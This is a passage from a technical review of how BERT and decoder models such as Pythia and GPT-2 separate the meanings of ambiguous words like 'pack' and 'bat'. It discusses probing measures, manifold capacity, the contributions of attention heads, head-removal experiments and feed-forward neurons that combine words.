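Mossing then joined the input vector for "pack" to those of the words on either side, giving 2,304 numbers per occurrence. The regression measure rose to 1.0, but the distance measure rose only to just above 0.6. This would be expected if a few cues, such as an "a" before the noun, determine the part of speech while most of the variation in the surrounding words is irrelevant to it. A noun near the border between the two groups could then easily have a verb as its closest neighbour.

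After the first layer, the vector for "pack" alone scored at least as well on the distance measure as the vector joined to its neighbours. The distance measure rose further after the second layer, then stayed about level through the rest of the network. The regression measure was already nearly perfect after the first layer, with or without the neighbours, so it had almost no room to improve.

"Stalk", "stem", "box" and "cuff", which can also be nouns or verbs, gave similar results. The distance measure was close to chance for the word's input vector and somewhat better when the neighbouring words were included. The measure for the word's own vector rose gradually over the first few layers and levelled off a little above the value for the input with neighbours.

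Mossing took this last difference as a sign that BERT selects useful information from the context and leaves out irrelevant details. If attention had simply copied the neighbouring vectors into "pack", it would have copied their irrelevant variation too. But the raw input covered only the two adjacent words, whereas attention can reach the whole line, so some of the improvement might come from useful words further away. Mossing could have tested this by including more neighbours in the raw input.

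### How much the five words can tell

The experiment was small. The subtitles came from *A Comparison of Homonym Meaning Frequency Estimates*, by Rice, Beekhuizen and colleagues, which drew at most 100 lines for each word, so the regression for "pack" had at most 50 lines for training and 50 for testing. A perfect score on 50 unseen lines is hard to get by luck, but a distance measure just above 0.6 is weaker evidence. Mossing did not report a control in which the noun and verb labels are shuffled many times and the measure is recomputed, which would show how far above 0.5 it goes by chance.

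He also did not compare BERT with an untrained network of the same design. Attention mixes information between words even when its weights are random, and the neighbouring words alone already allow perfect classification, so an untrained network might also score well on the regression measure after one layer. The rise in the distance measure is therefore the more interesting result, and the comparison is most important there.

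A more serious limitation is that Mossing used his own noun and verb labels for "pack" instead of the dataset's meaning labels. Two people had assigned each line to an entry in the Wordsmyth dictionary, which has separate entries for unrelated meanings, and for 90% of lines they confidently agreed on one of the first two entries. The two kinds of label can differ because a word can have unrelated meanings that are the same part of speech. Rice and colleagues report that raters disagreed on "I'm going to cuff you" because it could mean handcuffing someone or hitting them, and "cuff" is a verb in both cases.

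The choice of labels probably made the separation look larger than it is for most homonyms. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied 100 English homonyms, half with two meanings of the same part of speech and half with meanings of different parts of speech. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each meaning. For every layer of 21 models, the researchers compared the angles between a word's vectors within and across meanings:

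$$D = (S_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}}) - (S_{\text{cross}} - B_{\text{cross}})$$

Here $S$ is the average of 90 degrees minus the angle between two vectors, so a higher value means the vectors point in more similar directions. $B$ is the same quantity for randomly chosen words from the same sentences. In these models, the vectors of even unrelated words often point in similar directions. Subtracting $B$ corrects for this and for the general similarity of the sentences.

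In almost every model and layer, homonyms with different parts of speech separated further than those with the same one. "Pack", whose meanings differ in part of speech, is therefore an easier case than "bat", whose meanings are both nouns. In most of the models tested on English, the effect of part of speech peaked at an earlier layer than $D$ did. BERT-Base was an exception, so one can't assume that it sorts out grammar in its early layers and meaning in later ones.

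In BERT-Base, the average $D$ over all the homonyms peaked at 18.5 degrees after layer 7. It never exceeded 9.6 degrees in the smallest GPT-2, a decoder of similar size, or 16.9 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. BERT's access to later words probably explains part of the gap. But RoBERTa-Base, an encoder with nearly the same design as BERT-Base, reached only 11.4, so training details matter too.

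There is also direct evidence from single words whose occurrences were labelled by meaning. For *Shades of meaning* (2023), Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues took 500 passages containing the homonym "bark" and 500 containing the polysemous word "shade". They labelled each occurrence by its Italian translation in Google Translate, because Italian has different words for a dog's bark and a tree's. This gave two labels for "bark" and 14 for "shade", which three people checked. In the last layer of BERT-Large, the larger version of the model, the meanings of "bark" formed two groups with few links between them, while the meanings of "shade" overlapped.

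The results for "bark" show the same contrast as Mossing's two measures. The average cosine similarity was only slightly higher within a meaning (0.57) than between meanings (0.49). But when Cevoli and colleagues trained a simple classifier on half of the occurrences, using the labels that most of the human judges agreed on, it identified the meaning of the other half with 98% accuracy (84% for "shade"). Most of the variation between occurrences of "bark" is unrelated to which meaning is used, and a classifier trained on 250 examples can learn to ignore it. Part of speech may have helped a little, since the dog meaning can be a verb while the tree meaning is normally a noun.

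Without labels, the groups can be hard to find. *Homonym Identification using BERT* (Saha, 2021), a student project, averaged BERT's vectors for each WordNet sense of a word and tested whether clustering algorithms would group related senses together. For "light", the algorithms put senses to do with illumination in the same cluster as senses from an unrelated meaning. This is weak evidence, because averaging left only one point per sense, but it fits another result from Cevoli and colleagues. Across 641 words and about 2.6 million passages, the vectors of ambiguous words were more spread out than those of unambiguous words, and the vectors of polysemous words seemed even more spread out than those of homonyms. A wide spread therefore doesn't show that a word has unrelated meanings.

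### Manifold capacity

Mossing's measures apply to one word at a time. Mamou and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, measured how BERT separates many classes at once. They treated all the vectors of one class, such as all past-tense verbs, as a cloud of points, which they call a manifold. They measured how many such clouds a layer can hold while a linear classifier can still tell them apart.

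The definition works as follows. Take $P$ classes and assign each one at random to side A or side B. Then check whether a flat boundary can put all the points of the A classes on one side and all the points of the B classes on the other. This gets easier as the number of dimensions grows. Let $N_c$ be the number of dimensions at which a boundary exists for half of the random assignments. The manifold capacity is

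$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N_c}$$

If 80 classes need 400 dimensions, the capacity is 0.2. If the clouds tighten so that 200 dimensions are enough, the capacity doubles to 0.4.

Clouds with no structure still have some capacity, because a flat boundary in $N$ dimensions can typically separate about $2N$ unstructured points. With 50 points per class, the lower limit is therefore $2/50$, or 0.04. Mamou and colleagues mostly calculated capacity from a theory that relates it to three properties of the clouds: their radius, the number of dimensions they extend in, and how strongly their centres correlate. The theory's results closely matched those of a direct search for $N_c$ in BERT. They also ran the controls that Mossing's posts lack. Shuffling the labels reduced the capacity to about the lower limit, and an untrained network did not show the trained network's pattern.

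They applied the method to newspaper text in two ways. In one, they replaced a word with the mask symbol and took the vector at that position. In the other, they left the word visible.

At masked positions, capacity rose through the layers for individual words, parts of speech, types of name and a set of semantic categories. This is because BERT starts with no information about the missing word and has to predict it by the end. For a homonym, however, the relevant case is the one where the word is visible.

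At visible positions, the trend was reversed. The capacity for individual words was highest at the input, where all occurrences of a word have nearly the same vector, and fell steeply as each occurrence gained information from its context. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) likewise found that overlap due to a shared word form falls with depth in BERT (*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*). The capacity for parts of speech also fell, but less steeply. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the input already separates most parts of speech.

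This seems to contradict Mossing, who found that nouns and verbs move apart. Mamou and colleagues resolved the conflict by separately examining 25 ambiguous words that occur with at least three parts of speech, such as "back", "close" and "face". For these words, the capacity for parts of speech rose above its first-layer value, and the clouds became smaller and less correlated. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. Plots of the vectors suggested why the overall trend was different. The occurrences of each word spread out with depth and began to mix with those of other words, but within the cloud for a single word, the parts of speech moved apart.

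The result agrees with Mossing's and is based on more words and better controls, but it is even weaker evidence about meaning. The labels distinguish forms such as the past tense "cut" and the past participle "cut", which mean much the same thing. BERT's handling of grammar could entirely explain an increase in capacity on these labels.

Whether deeper layers separate parts of speech better also depends on how many examples the classifier gets. When Mamou and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from 80% of the visible words, accuracy rose through the layers, but with only 10% it fell, even though the vectors were the same. Mossing's two measures also distinguished between having many examples and having few, but for "pack" the deeper layers did better when examples were few. The results probably differ because he compared occurrences of a single word, while Mamou and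 colleagues mixed many words together.

After Mamou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, the capacity for these classes at visible positions rose through the layers instead of falling. This is another reason to study the original BERT instead of a fine-tuned one.

These studies differ on which layer of BERT-Base separates meanings best. Mossing's distance measure levels off after the first few layers, the angles in the study by Ma and colleagues peak at layer 7, and the nearest-average classifier of Coenen and colleagues does best at the last layer. The studies also differ in their words, their labels and the quantities they measure. Mossing's measure depends only on which of two distances is smaller, so it can stay level while the gap between them grows or shrinks. In all three studies the separation starts early, so the heads in the first few layers are good candidates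 for carrying the cue.

### Why separation does not reveal the mechanism

Very different mechanisms could produce the same separation. In one network, an attention head might copy the preceding word into every token, whether or not the token is ambiguous. The noun "pack" would then carry information about "a", and the verb about "to", so a classifier could tell them apart. In another network, a feed-forward layer might combine "pack" with its cue to produce a signal for one meaning. Both mechanisms would raise Mossing's measures after the first layer.

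Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses and joined each pair with "and". One pair combined "went to London" with "went prone on his stomach". After the sentences were joined, the share of words whose last-layer vectors were closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Since the researchers changed the context themselves, this is good evidence that context moves the vector. But it doesn't show whether the information reached "went" from the other "went" or directly from "London" or "stomach".

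Coenen and colleagues concluded that tokens absorb meaning indiscriminately from all their neighbours. Their control complicates this, because adding a random sentence did not change how close the word's vector was to the average vector for the right sense relative to the average for the wrong one. The added sentence might have pulled the vector away from both averages equally, or attention might have mostly ignored it. One could distinguish these explanations by inspecting the attention heads, but not by measuring distances to the two averages.

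Separation also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the difference. The distance measure, in turn, can miss a separation that exists. For example, four occurrences of "bat" could have vectors with two coordinates, where the first is 0 or 10 depending on the topic of the sentence, and the second is 1 for the club and −1 for the animal. The clubs are then at $(0, 1)$ and $(10, 1)$, and the animals at $(0, -1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Each occurrence is 10 away from the other one with the same meaning, and 2 and about 10.2 away from the two with the other meaning. The distance measure is exactly 0.5, even though the sign of the second coordinate separates the meanings perfectly.

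Suppose two networks, A and B, both produce these four vectors, but A's later layers use only the second coordinate and B's use only the first. Only A's predictions would depend on the meaning of "bat", yet every measurement of the four vectors would give the same result in both networks.

A recent study of decoders suggests that the size of the separation can be a poor guide to its influence. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the vectors of ambiguous words in sentences that called for different meanings. In the smallest GPT-2, the average cosine distance rose from 0.07 in the early layers to 0.22 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.17 in the late layers. But when they converted each layer's vectors into predictions of the next word, the predictions continued to diverge up to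 the late layers. Models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

Scott and colleagues then swapped vectors between the two sentences. After a swap in the early layers of GPT-2, 34% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence that had supplied the vector, compared with about 97% after a swap in the late layers. Part of this increase is expected because a swap close to the output leaves the network few layers to change the prediction.

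The distances also reflect more than word meaning. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with a sentence about going to the bank to deposit money. When a decoder processes "bank" in the first sentence, it has read only "The", so its vector can't reflect the river. Some of the distance must come from the different words before "bank". For one of the models, Scott and colleagues compared the homonym distances with those for a word in two orderings of the same sentence, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The homonyms were much further apart, but a fairer comparison would have used two different sentences with the same meaning of "bank", as Ma and colleagues did.

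These problems weaken the study as an account of how decoders handle ambiguity, but its late-layer results show that two vectors can move closer together and still produce different predictions. The angles that Ma and colleagues measured in BERT-Base also peak before the last layer, at layer 7. The smaller angles after that peak are therefore no reason to leave layers 8 to 12 out of the search for a circuit.

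## How attention heads bring the context to the ambiguous word

Only attention heads can carry the cue from "wooden" or "hungry" to "bat". Some heads in the first few layers probably do this, since the meanings begin to separate there. A large attention weight from "bat" to "wooden" is not enough to identify such a head, because it doesn't show what the head copies or whether the copied information affects how the model interprets "bat".

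### Selecting a token and copying from it

The four matrices of an attention head work in pairs. For a head that updates token $i$, the score of token $j$ before the softmax, and the vector that the head then adds at $i$ because of $j$, are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

These formulas leave out the learned constants that BERT adds to the queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues call the first computation the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit. Both reduce each 768-dimensional vector to 64 numbers, so a head can copy at most a 64-dimensional part of it.

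Let $i$ be "bat" and $j$ be "wooden". The score depends on both words, but "bat" affects the copied vector only through the weight $a_{ij}$, which makes the vector longer or shorter. In the first layer, the vector for "wooden" reflects only its spelling and position. A first-layer head therefore adds the same vector, apart from its length, to "bat" in "the wooden bat" and to "chair" in "the wooden chair". That vector might represent something like being made of wood, but it can't be specific to the choice between club and animal, because "chair" has neither meaning. If a first-layer head copies the information from "wooden", another component has to combine it with "bat" afterwards.

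The query-key circuit could produce a large weight on "wooden" in at least three ways. It could use position, which the input vectors contain, and always favour the preceding token. It could use grammar and favour the adjective that describes the noun. Or it could use meaning, with a query for "bat" that matches the keys of words related to materials, sport or animals. All three give the same weights for "wooden bat", but only the first fails when other words separate the adjective from the noun.

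Some of BERT's heads follow grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) treated the word with the largest weight as a head's prediction of a grammatically related word. Some heads were very accurate, although BERT had no explicit training in grammar. For many relations, however, the heads did only slightly better than a simple baseline.

### Why a large weight can mean a small contribution

A head's weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. It can do this harmlessly if the token it favours has a very short copied vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length (norm) of the whole contribution:

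$$\lVert c_{ij} \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert$$

Here is an invented example for one head updating "bat".

| Token | Attention weight | Length of copied vector before weighting | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| "wooden" | 0.20 | 6.0 | 1.20 |

Judged by its weights, this head mostly ignores the cue. Yet "wooden" contributes more than the other two tokens together.

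The vectors differ enough in length to matter. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-Base and found that, in one head of layer 2, vector lengths before weighting ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Separators often received very large attention weights but contributed little, and the larger their weight, the shorter their vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. An informative and fairly rare cue such as "wooden" is therefore likely to contribute more than its weight suggests, while a common word such as "the" is likely to contribute less.

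A contribution's length does not show its direction. A head might copy a long vector from "wooden" that encodes the word's role as an adjective but does not help identify which kind of bat is meant. Contributions from two tokens or two heads can also cancel out. One could first find the direction $d$ that separates the club meaning from the animal meaning in the layer's output, then compute $d \cdot c_{ij}$ for each head. This would measure how far the head moves "bat" towards one meaning, although BERT's normalisation steps would complicate the calculation.

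Long inputs create another difficulty. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a sequence is sufficiently longer than a head's 64 dimensions, infinitely many sets of attention weights can produce the same output. The head then has more value vectors than dimensions, so some are combinations of others, and weight can shift between them without changing the output. The sentences in RAW-C are far too short for this, which is another reason to prefer them to long Wikipedia passages.

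A related problem remains even in short sentences, because in the deeper layers the vector at the position of "wooden" no longer represents that word alone. Brunner and colleagues estimated how sensitive each hidden vector in BERT-Base was to each input token. The token at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. A head in layer 7 that attends from "bat" to the position of "wooden" may therefore be copying information that came from elsewhere in the sentence.

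### Measuring the effect on the whole layer

A head's contribution is only one part of a layer's output, which also depends on the residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extended the norm measure to the residual connection and the first normalisation step. It compared the length of the combined contribution from other tokens with the length of the token's own contribution. In models like BERT, the other tokens' share was well below one half.

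Value zeroing takes in the rest of the layer as well. The method, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced, replaces the value vector of "wooden" with zeros in every head of one layer and leaves all queries and keys alone. The attention weights stay as they were, but nothing from "wooden" reaches "bat". The score is the cosine distance between the layer's new output for "bat" and its original output:

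$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(x_i'^{\,\neg j},\; x_i'\right)$$

Here $x_i'$ is the normal output at position $i$, and $x_i'^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without the value of token $j$. Deleting "wooden" from the layer's input would also remove its key and so change how every head distributes its attention.

The paper tested several measures on grammatical agreement, where the relevant cue is known. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", only "pictures" shows that the gap needs "do" rather than "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time. Raw attention weights identified the cue less well than random scores, while the norms of contributions did considerably better and value zeroing did best. The norm measure that included the residual connection and normalisation made it look as if BERT hardly used the cue, but value zeroing, which also includes the feed-forward layer, showed that it did.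 The feed-forward layer may magnify a small difference that attention introduces, though the two measures also differ in other ways.

Scoring a measure by whether it highlights the right word assumes that BERT relies on that word. That assumption is reasonable when the word is the only evidence and BERT is nearly always right, but homonyms often have several cues. Value zeroing also acts on all 12 heads at once, so it identifies a token and a layer but not a head. Zeroing the value in one head at a time would be a simple extension.

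### Early evidence from translation models

Researchers studied how attention helps with ambiguous words before BERT became the usual model to examine. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, examined a transformer that translated German into English. Its encoder processed the German sentence, and its decoder produced the English translation word by word while attending to the encoder's hidden vectors. The researchers expected the decoder to attend more to the surrounding German words when it translated an ambiguous noun, such as "Schlange" (a snake or a line of people), because those words contain the cue to its meaning.

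Tang and colleagues found the opposite. When translating ambiguous nouns, the decoder gave the noun itself an average attention weight of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for nouns in general and 0.57 for all words. Translations were also more accurate when this weight was larger. They concluded that the model did not disambiguate nouns mainly through the decoder's attention to the source, and that the encoder had probably already put the context into the noun's vector. But they had not tested the encoder, and their evidence came from attention weights, which only loosely reflect how much each word actually contributes.

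*Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tested the idea a year later. A small classifier received a vector for the ambiguous noun and a vector for a possible translation, and judged whether they matched. With the noun's input vector, which is the same in every sentence, the classifier was right 63.2% of the time. With the vector from the encoder's last layer, it was right 97.2% of the time. The first layer alone produced most of this improvement. Vectors from the decoder raised accuracy slightly, to 98.3%.

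The same study looked at attention within the encoder, the closest parallel to BERT. In the first layer, 87% of the ambiguous nouns had their largest attention weight on themselves. From the second layer on, much more weight went to other words. Ambiguous nouns had less weight on themselves than nouns in general did, and from the second layer their attention was concentrated on fewer words. Tang and colleagues took this as a sign that attention detects ambiguity. The results suggest this, but ambiguous nouns may also differ from other nouns in frequency or in the sentences they occur in, and either difference could affect the weights.

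In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) studied speech recognition for French words that sound alike, such as "livre" and "livres". Encoder-only models used cues from neighbouring words in the encoder, but models with both an encoder and a decoder mostly did so in the decoder. BERT has no decoder, so its encoder has to use these cues.

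### Candidate heads in the Pythia models

Rivière and Trott carried out the most detailed search for heads that disambiguate words, using the Pythia models, which are decoders with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released copies of each model saved at many points during training, so researchers can track how an ability and a head's behaviour develop together.

Since a decoder cannot use later cues, Rivière and Trott used the 504 sentence pairs in RAW-C whose target word is a noun, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Of these, 318 involve polysemous words and 186 homonyms. For each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors and calculated how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses were. The result is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances account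 for.

At the end of training, $R^2$ was 0.15 for the 14-million-parameter model and 0.524 for the 410-million-parameter model. The best result was 0.598, from a model with 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people. So most of the improvement from size came by 410 million parameters. The smallest model did best at layer 3 of 6, and the 410-million-parameter model did best at its last layer, the 24th.

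$R^2$ rose abruptly between about 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. The smallest model was close to its final score after 1.4% of its training. Rivière and Trott then looked for heads whose attention from the noun to the cue rose at the same time as $R^2$. In the smallest model, two heads in layer 3 stood out, which they call (3,1) and (3,2) by layer and head number. By the end of training, (3,2) gave the cue an average attention weight of 0.76.

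Such a match in timing is weak evidence, because language models learn many things in that early period. Rivière and Trott themselves found that the smallest model's preference for normal word order ("wooden beam" over "beam wooden") also developed in sudden steps, and that it predicted $R^2$ better than the amount of training did. The heads might have been learning how adjectives combine with nouns in general.

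### Moving and changing the cue

Rivière and Trott first compared each head's attention to the cue with its attention to preceding tokens in general. Head (3,2) often attended to the preceding token, but it attended even more to cues. Head (3,1) also attended more to cues during training, but the paper's plot shows only (3,2) still doing so at the end.

Heads (3,1) and (3,2) behaved differently when extra words came between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head (3,1) still attended to "friendly", while (3,2) mostly attended to "of". Without the extra words, the two heads had looked like parts of the same mechanism. Head (3,2) mainly follows position, which works when an adjective is next to its noun, as it usually is in English.

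Changing the cue's part of speech disrupted both more. In the smallest model, other heads attended to the cue when a verb determined the noun's meaning, as in "He swung the bat", or a noun determined a verb's, as in "The pond was drained". Most of these heads were in layer 6. The heads for verb cues were almost entirely different from those for noun cues, so the model had no single head that found every kind of cue.

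The 410-million-parameter model had heads that came close to this. Several, including head 14 of layer 1, still attended to the cue when its position changed and when it was a verb or noun. Rivière and Trott combined all their test results into one index of how consistently a head attended to cues and how closely its attention followed $R^2$ during training. They chose the six highest-scoring heads for the next experiment.

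### Removing the heads

Rivière and Trott disabled these heads to test whether the models needed them. In one version they set the head's query and key matrices to zero, and in the other they reset them to their values after the first training step. They compared the drop in $R^2$ with the drop from disabling other heads in the same layer.

The effect was clear in the smallest model. Across training, zeroing the candidate heads reduced $R^2$ in layer 3 by 0.03 more than zeroing the comparison heads did, and restoring their early values reduced it by 0.05 more than doing the same to the comparison heads. As a share of the intact model's $R^2$, these extra losses were 21 and 33 percentage points. Head (3,1) mattered more early in training and (3,2) mattered more later, so (3,2) seems to have taken over from (3,1). Since (3,2) mostly follows position, the finished model appears to rely on the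 less general method.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the extra loss averaged about 0.001 across layers, roughly a thirtieth of the effect in the smallest model. It appeared only in the first half of the network, and the best layer showed none. The clearest causal evidence therefore comes from the model that disambiguates worst. The heads that behave most like general cue-finders seem barely necessary.

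### Why the effect in the larger model is so weak

Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's heads overlap in function. It has 384 heads, compared with 24 in the smallest model, so if one fails, others may copy the same cue. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how such redundancy misleads experiments. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant, but removing both does serious damage. The effect disappears in the later layers, which fits this explanation, since those layers could bring in the cue by another route.

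But the six heads may have been the wrong ones. Rivière and Trott chose them for attending to cues in many kinds of sentence, then measured the damage only on the original sentences, where the cue comes right before the noun. They acknowledge that the most consistent heads may not be the ones that matter most in those sentences. The index also relied on attention weights, so a head could score highly while copying almost nothing from the cue. Kadem and Zheng cite earlier experiments in which removing heads with large average weights did little harm, while less conspicuous heads were essential.

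The method of disabling the heads may also have hidden part of their contribution. With the query and key matrices set to zero, a head's attention no longer depends on the words, but its value and output matrices still work. If the head spreads its attention evenly over the five words of "She liked the marinated lamb", "marinated" still gets a weight of 0.2. The experiment therefore measures only part of the head's contribution, the part that depends on selecting the cue. However, the same limitation applied to the smallest model, and the effect there was clear.

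Single heads might also be the wrong unit to study. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on artificial sequences for which the necessary computation was known in advance. The models often spread one computation over several heads and used one head for several computations. What had to be right was the sum of the heads' contributions. This differs from redundancy, because none of the heads does the complete job. For "wooden" and "bat", the quantity to measure would be the cue's total contribution in a layer:

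$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{ij}^{h}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, x_j$$

Removing heads in groups would help to decide between these explanations. If removing either of two heads alone lowers $R^2$ by 0.001, but removing both lowers it by 0.05, each can compensate for the loss of the other. If removing all six candidates together lowers $R^2$ no more than removing six random heads from the same layers, the candidates were probably the wrong heads. A fair test would replace each head's output with its average over many sentences rather than with zero, because the later layers may never normally receive an output of zero.

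The weak effect on $R^2$ also does not prove that the model can do without these heads, because distances between vectors may not reflect a difference that later layers use. Checking the model's predictions after the ambiguous word would be a stricter test.

### Ambiguous words or all words

Rivière and Trott did not test whether the attention heads they studied are specific to ambiguous words. They propose testing this by comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", since "pork" is unambiguous.

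Attention heads could in principle play a special role in disambiguation, even in the first layer, because the query is computed from a vector that identifies the ambiguous word. Training could therefore give "bat" a query that draws more on its neighbours than the query for "chair" does. The lower self-attention of ambiguous nouns in the translation encoder is consistent with this, but the link between $R^2$ and normal word order in the smallest Pythia model suggests that the heads are general-purpose.

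The experiments on Pythia changed only the query and key matrices, so what the heads copy is also unknown. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) describes a way to find out. The method subtracts the internal vector of one sentence from that of a closely matched sentence, then uses the model's output matrix to convert the difference into word scores. In Phi-2, a decoder with 2.7 billion parameters, the vectors for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" each gave common words such as "not" and "more". Their difference gave "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". The method also works on the output of a single head.

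Tuomi found the results clearest when the two sentences have the same word at the position under study and lead the model to predict the same word there. A homonym in BERT meets both conditions, since "bat" is the input and the correct output in both sentences. BERT applies another nonlinear step before it scores words, so the method would need some adaptation. The words the method produces are also a poor basis for comparing models. In five networks that differed only in their random starting values, the top ten words hardly overlapped, even though all five made the same distinction.

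### What may not carry over to BERT

The specific heads found in Pythia won't carry over to BERT. Rivière and Trott repeated their search in nine more copies of the smallest Pythia model, trained from different random starting values. The improvement came at about the same time in all of them, but the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in roughly half and in layer 4 in the rest. Since the location varies even between copies of one model, a Pythia head's layer number is no guide to where to look in BERT.

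The more important difference is that Pythia's heads, unlike BERT's, could not learn to use cues that follow the ambiguous word. The 168 verb pairs that Rivière and Trott had to leave out would therefore be useful for studying BERT, because in them a phrase after the verb determines its meaning, such as "the promise" after "broke".

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* how much later words affect BERT's vectors. Using five-word sentences, they trained classifiers to identify a property of one word, such as whether the object was a living thing, from another word's vector. This worked well from every position in BERT, but largely failed in a Llama decoder when the vector came from a word before the one being classified. Further training that let the Llama model attend in both directions mostly fixed this, but made its vectors worse at representing earlier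 words. Attention in both directions thus seems to change how a model uses the preceding context too, so information from even an earlier cue, like "wooden" in "wooden bat", may reach the ambiguous word differently in BERT than in a decoder.

Another comparison found that BERT and GPT-2 rely on different cues when a text contains several. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, used short biographies in which two to six words, such as "actress" or "she", indicated the gender of a final pronoun. According to value zeroing, BERT's vector for the masked pronoun drew mostly on the earliest cues, while GPT-2 drew mostly on the latest. The researchers then replaced the value vector of one cue at a time with the one from a version of the text about a person of the opposite gender, and the effects on the predicted pronoun followed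 the same pattern. Although the study tested gender at a masked pronoun rather than word sense at a visible noun, it suggests that a decoder's reliance on the nearest cue is a poor starting assumption for BERT.

Attention in both directions also lets information travel from the ambiguous word to the cue and back, which is impossible in a decoder. In Pythia, "wooden" can't receive information from "bat" because "bat" comes after it. In BERT, a head in layer 1 could copy "bat" to the position of "wooden", where the feed-forward layer could combine the two. A head in layer 2 could then copy the result back to "bat". The feed-forward layer would determine the meaning at the position of "wooden", and the second head would copy information specific to wooden bats, which a first-layer head cannot do. One could test this by blocking all heads in layer 1 from copying "bat" to "wooden" and checking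 whether the two meanings of "bat" still separate in the layers above.

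## How feed-forward neurons respond to word form and to meaning

After an attention head copies information from "wooden" to "bat", the vector for "bat" reflects both words. That might be enough for the rest of the network to treat the bat as a club, or a feed-forward layer might first have to combine the information from both words into something neither carries alone. The measurements of separation fit both possibilities, but the circuits would differ.

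### Adding the cue or combining it with the word

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron, which is how *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes it:

$$\operatorname{FFN}(x) = b_2 + \sum_{k} g(w_k \cdot x + b_k)\, u_k$$

Here $w_k$ is neuron $k$'s row of $W_1$, and $u_k$ is its column of $W_2$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares each neuron to a memory entry, with $w_k$ as the key and $u_k$ as the value.

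This example uses vectors of only two numbers. The first is 1 for "bat" and 0 for the unambiguous "thing". The second is 1 if attention has brought in "wooden" and 0 if it has brought in "hungry". A neuron adds the two numbers, subtracts 1 and applies $g$.

| Phrase | Vector | Sum minus 1 | Response with a sharp cut-off at zero | Response with GELU, as in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wooden bat | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
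| hungry bat | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wooden thing | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hungry thing | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −0.16 |

With the sharp cut-off, the neuron responds only when "bat" and "wooden" are both present. Its $u_k$ can therefore add something true of clubs but not of wooden things in general, such as a link to sport.

Even without this neuron, the vectors for the two bats differ, and a probe could separate them perfectly using the second number. But this difference is the same as the one between a wooden thing and a hungry thing. Attention has simply added the cue. One can distinguish addition from combination by comparing the effect of the cue on the two words:

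$$I = \big[r(\text{wooden bat}) - r(\text{hungry bat})\big] - \big[r(\text{wooden thing}) - r(\text{hungry thing})\big]$$

$I$ is 0 if the response $r$ is the sum of one part that depends only on the word and another that depends only on the cue. For the neuron in the table, $I$ is 1, or 0.68 with GELU.

Addition is enough when the cue alone points to the right answer, as "wooden" does for "broken", but not for "fruit bat", where "fruit" suggests an animal only in combination with "bat". Some component has to combine the two words, though not necessarily a feed-forward neuron at the position of "bat". The softmax and normalisation steps are also nonlinear, and a neuron in a later layer may receive a combination that an earlier layer has already made.

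### Neurons that combine words

The clearest examples of such neurons come from decoders. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 compounds whose words mean something different on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They found many neurons that responded to a compound but mostly not to either word in other pairs. But when they ran far more text through the models, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model they studied responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

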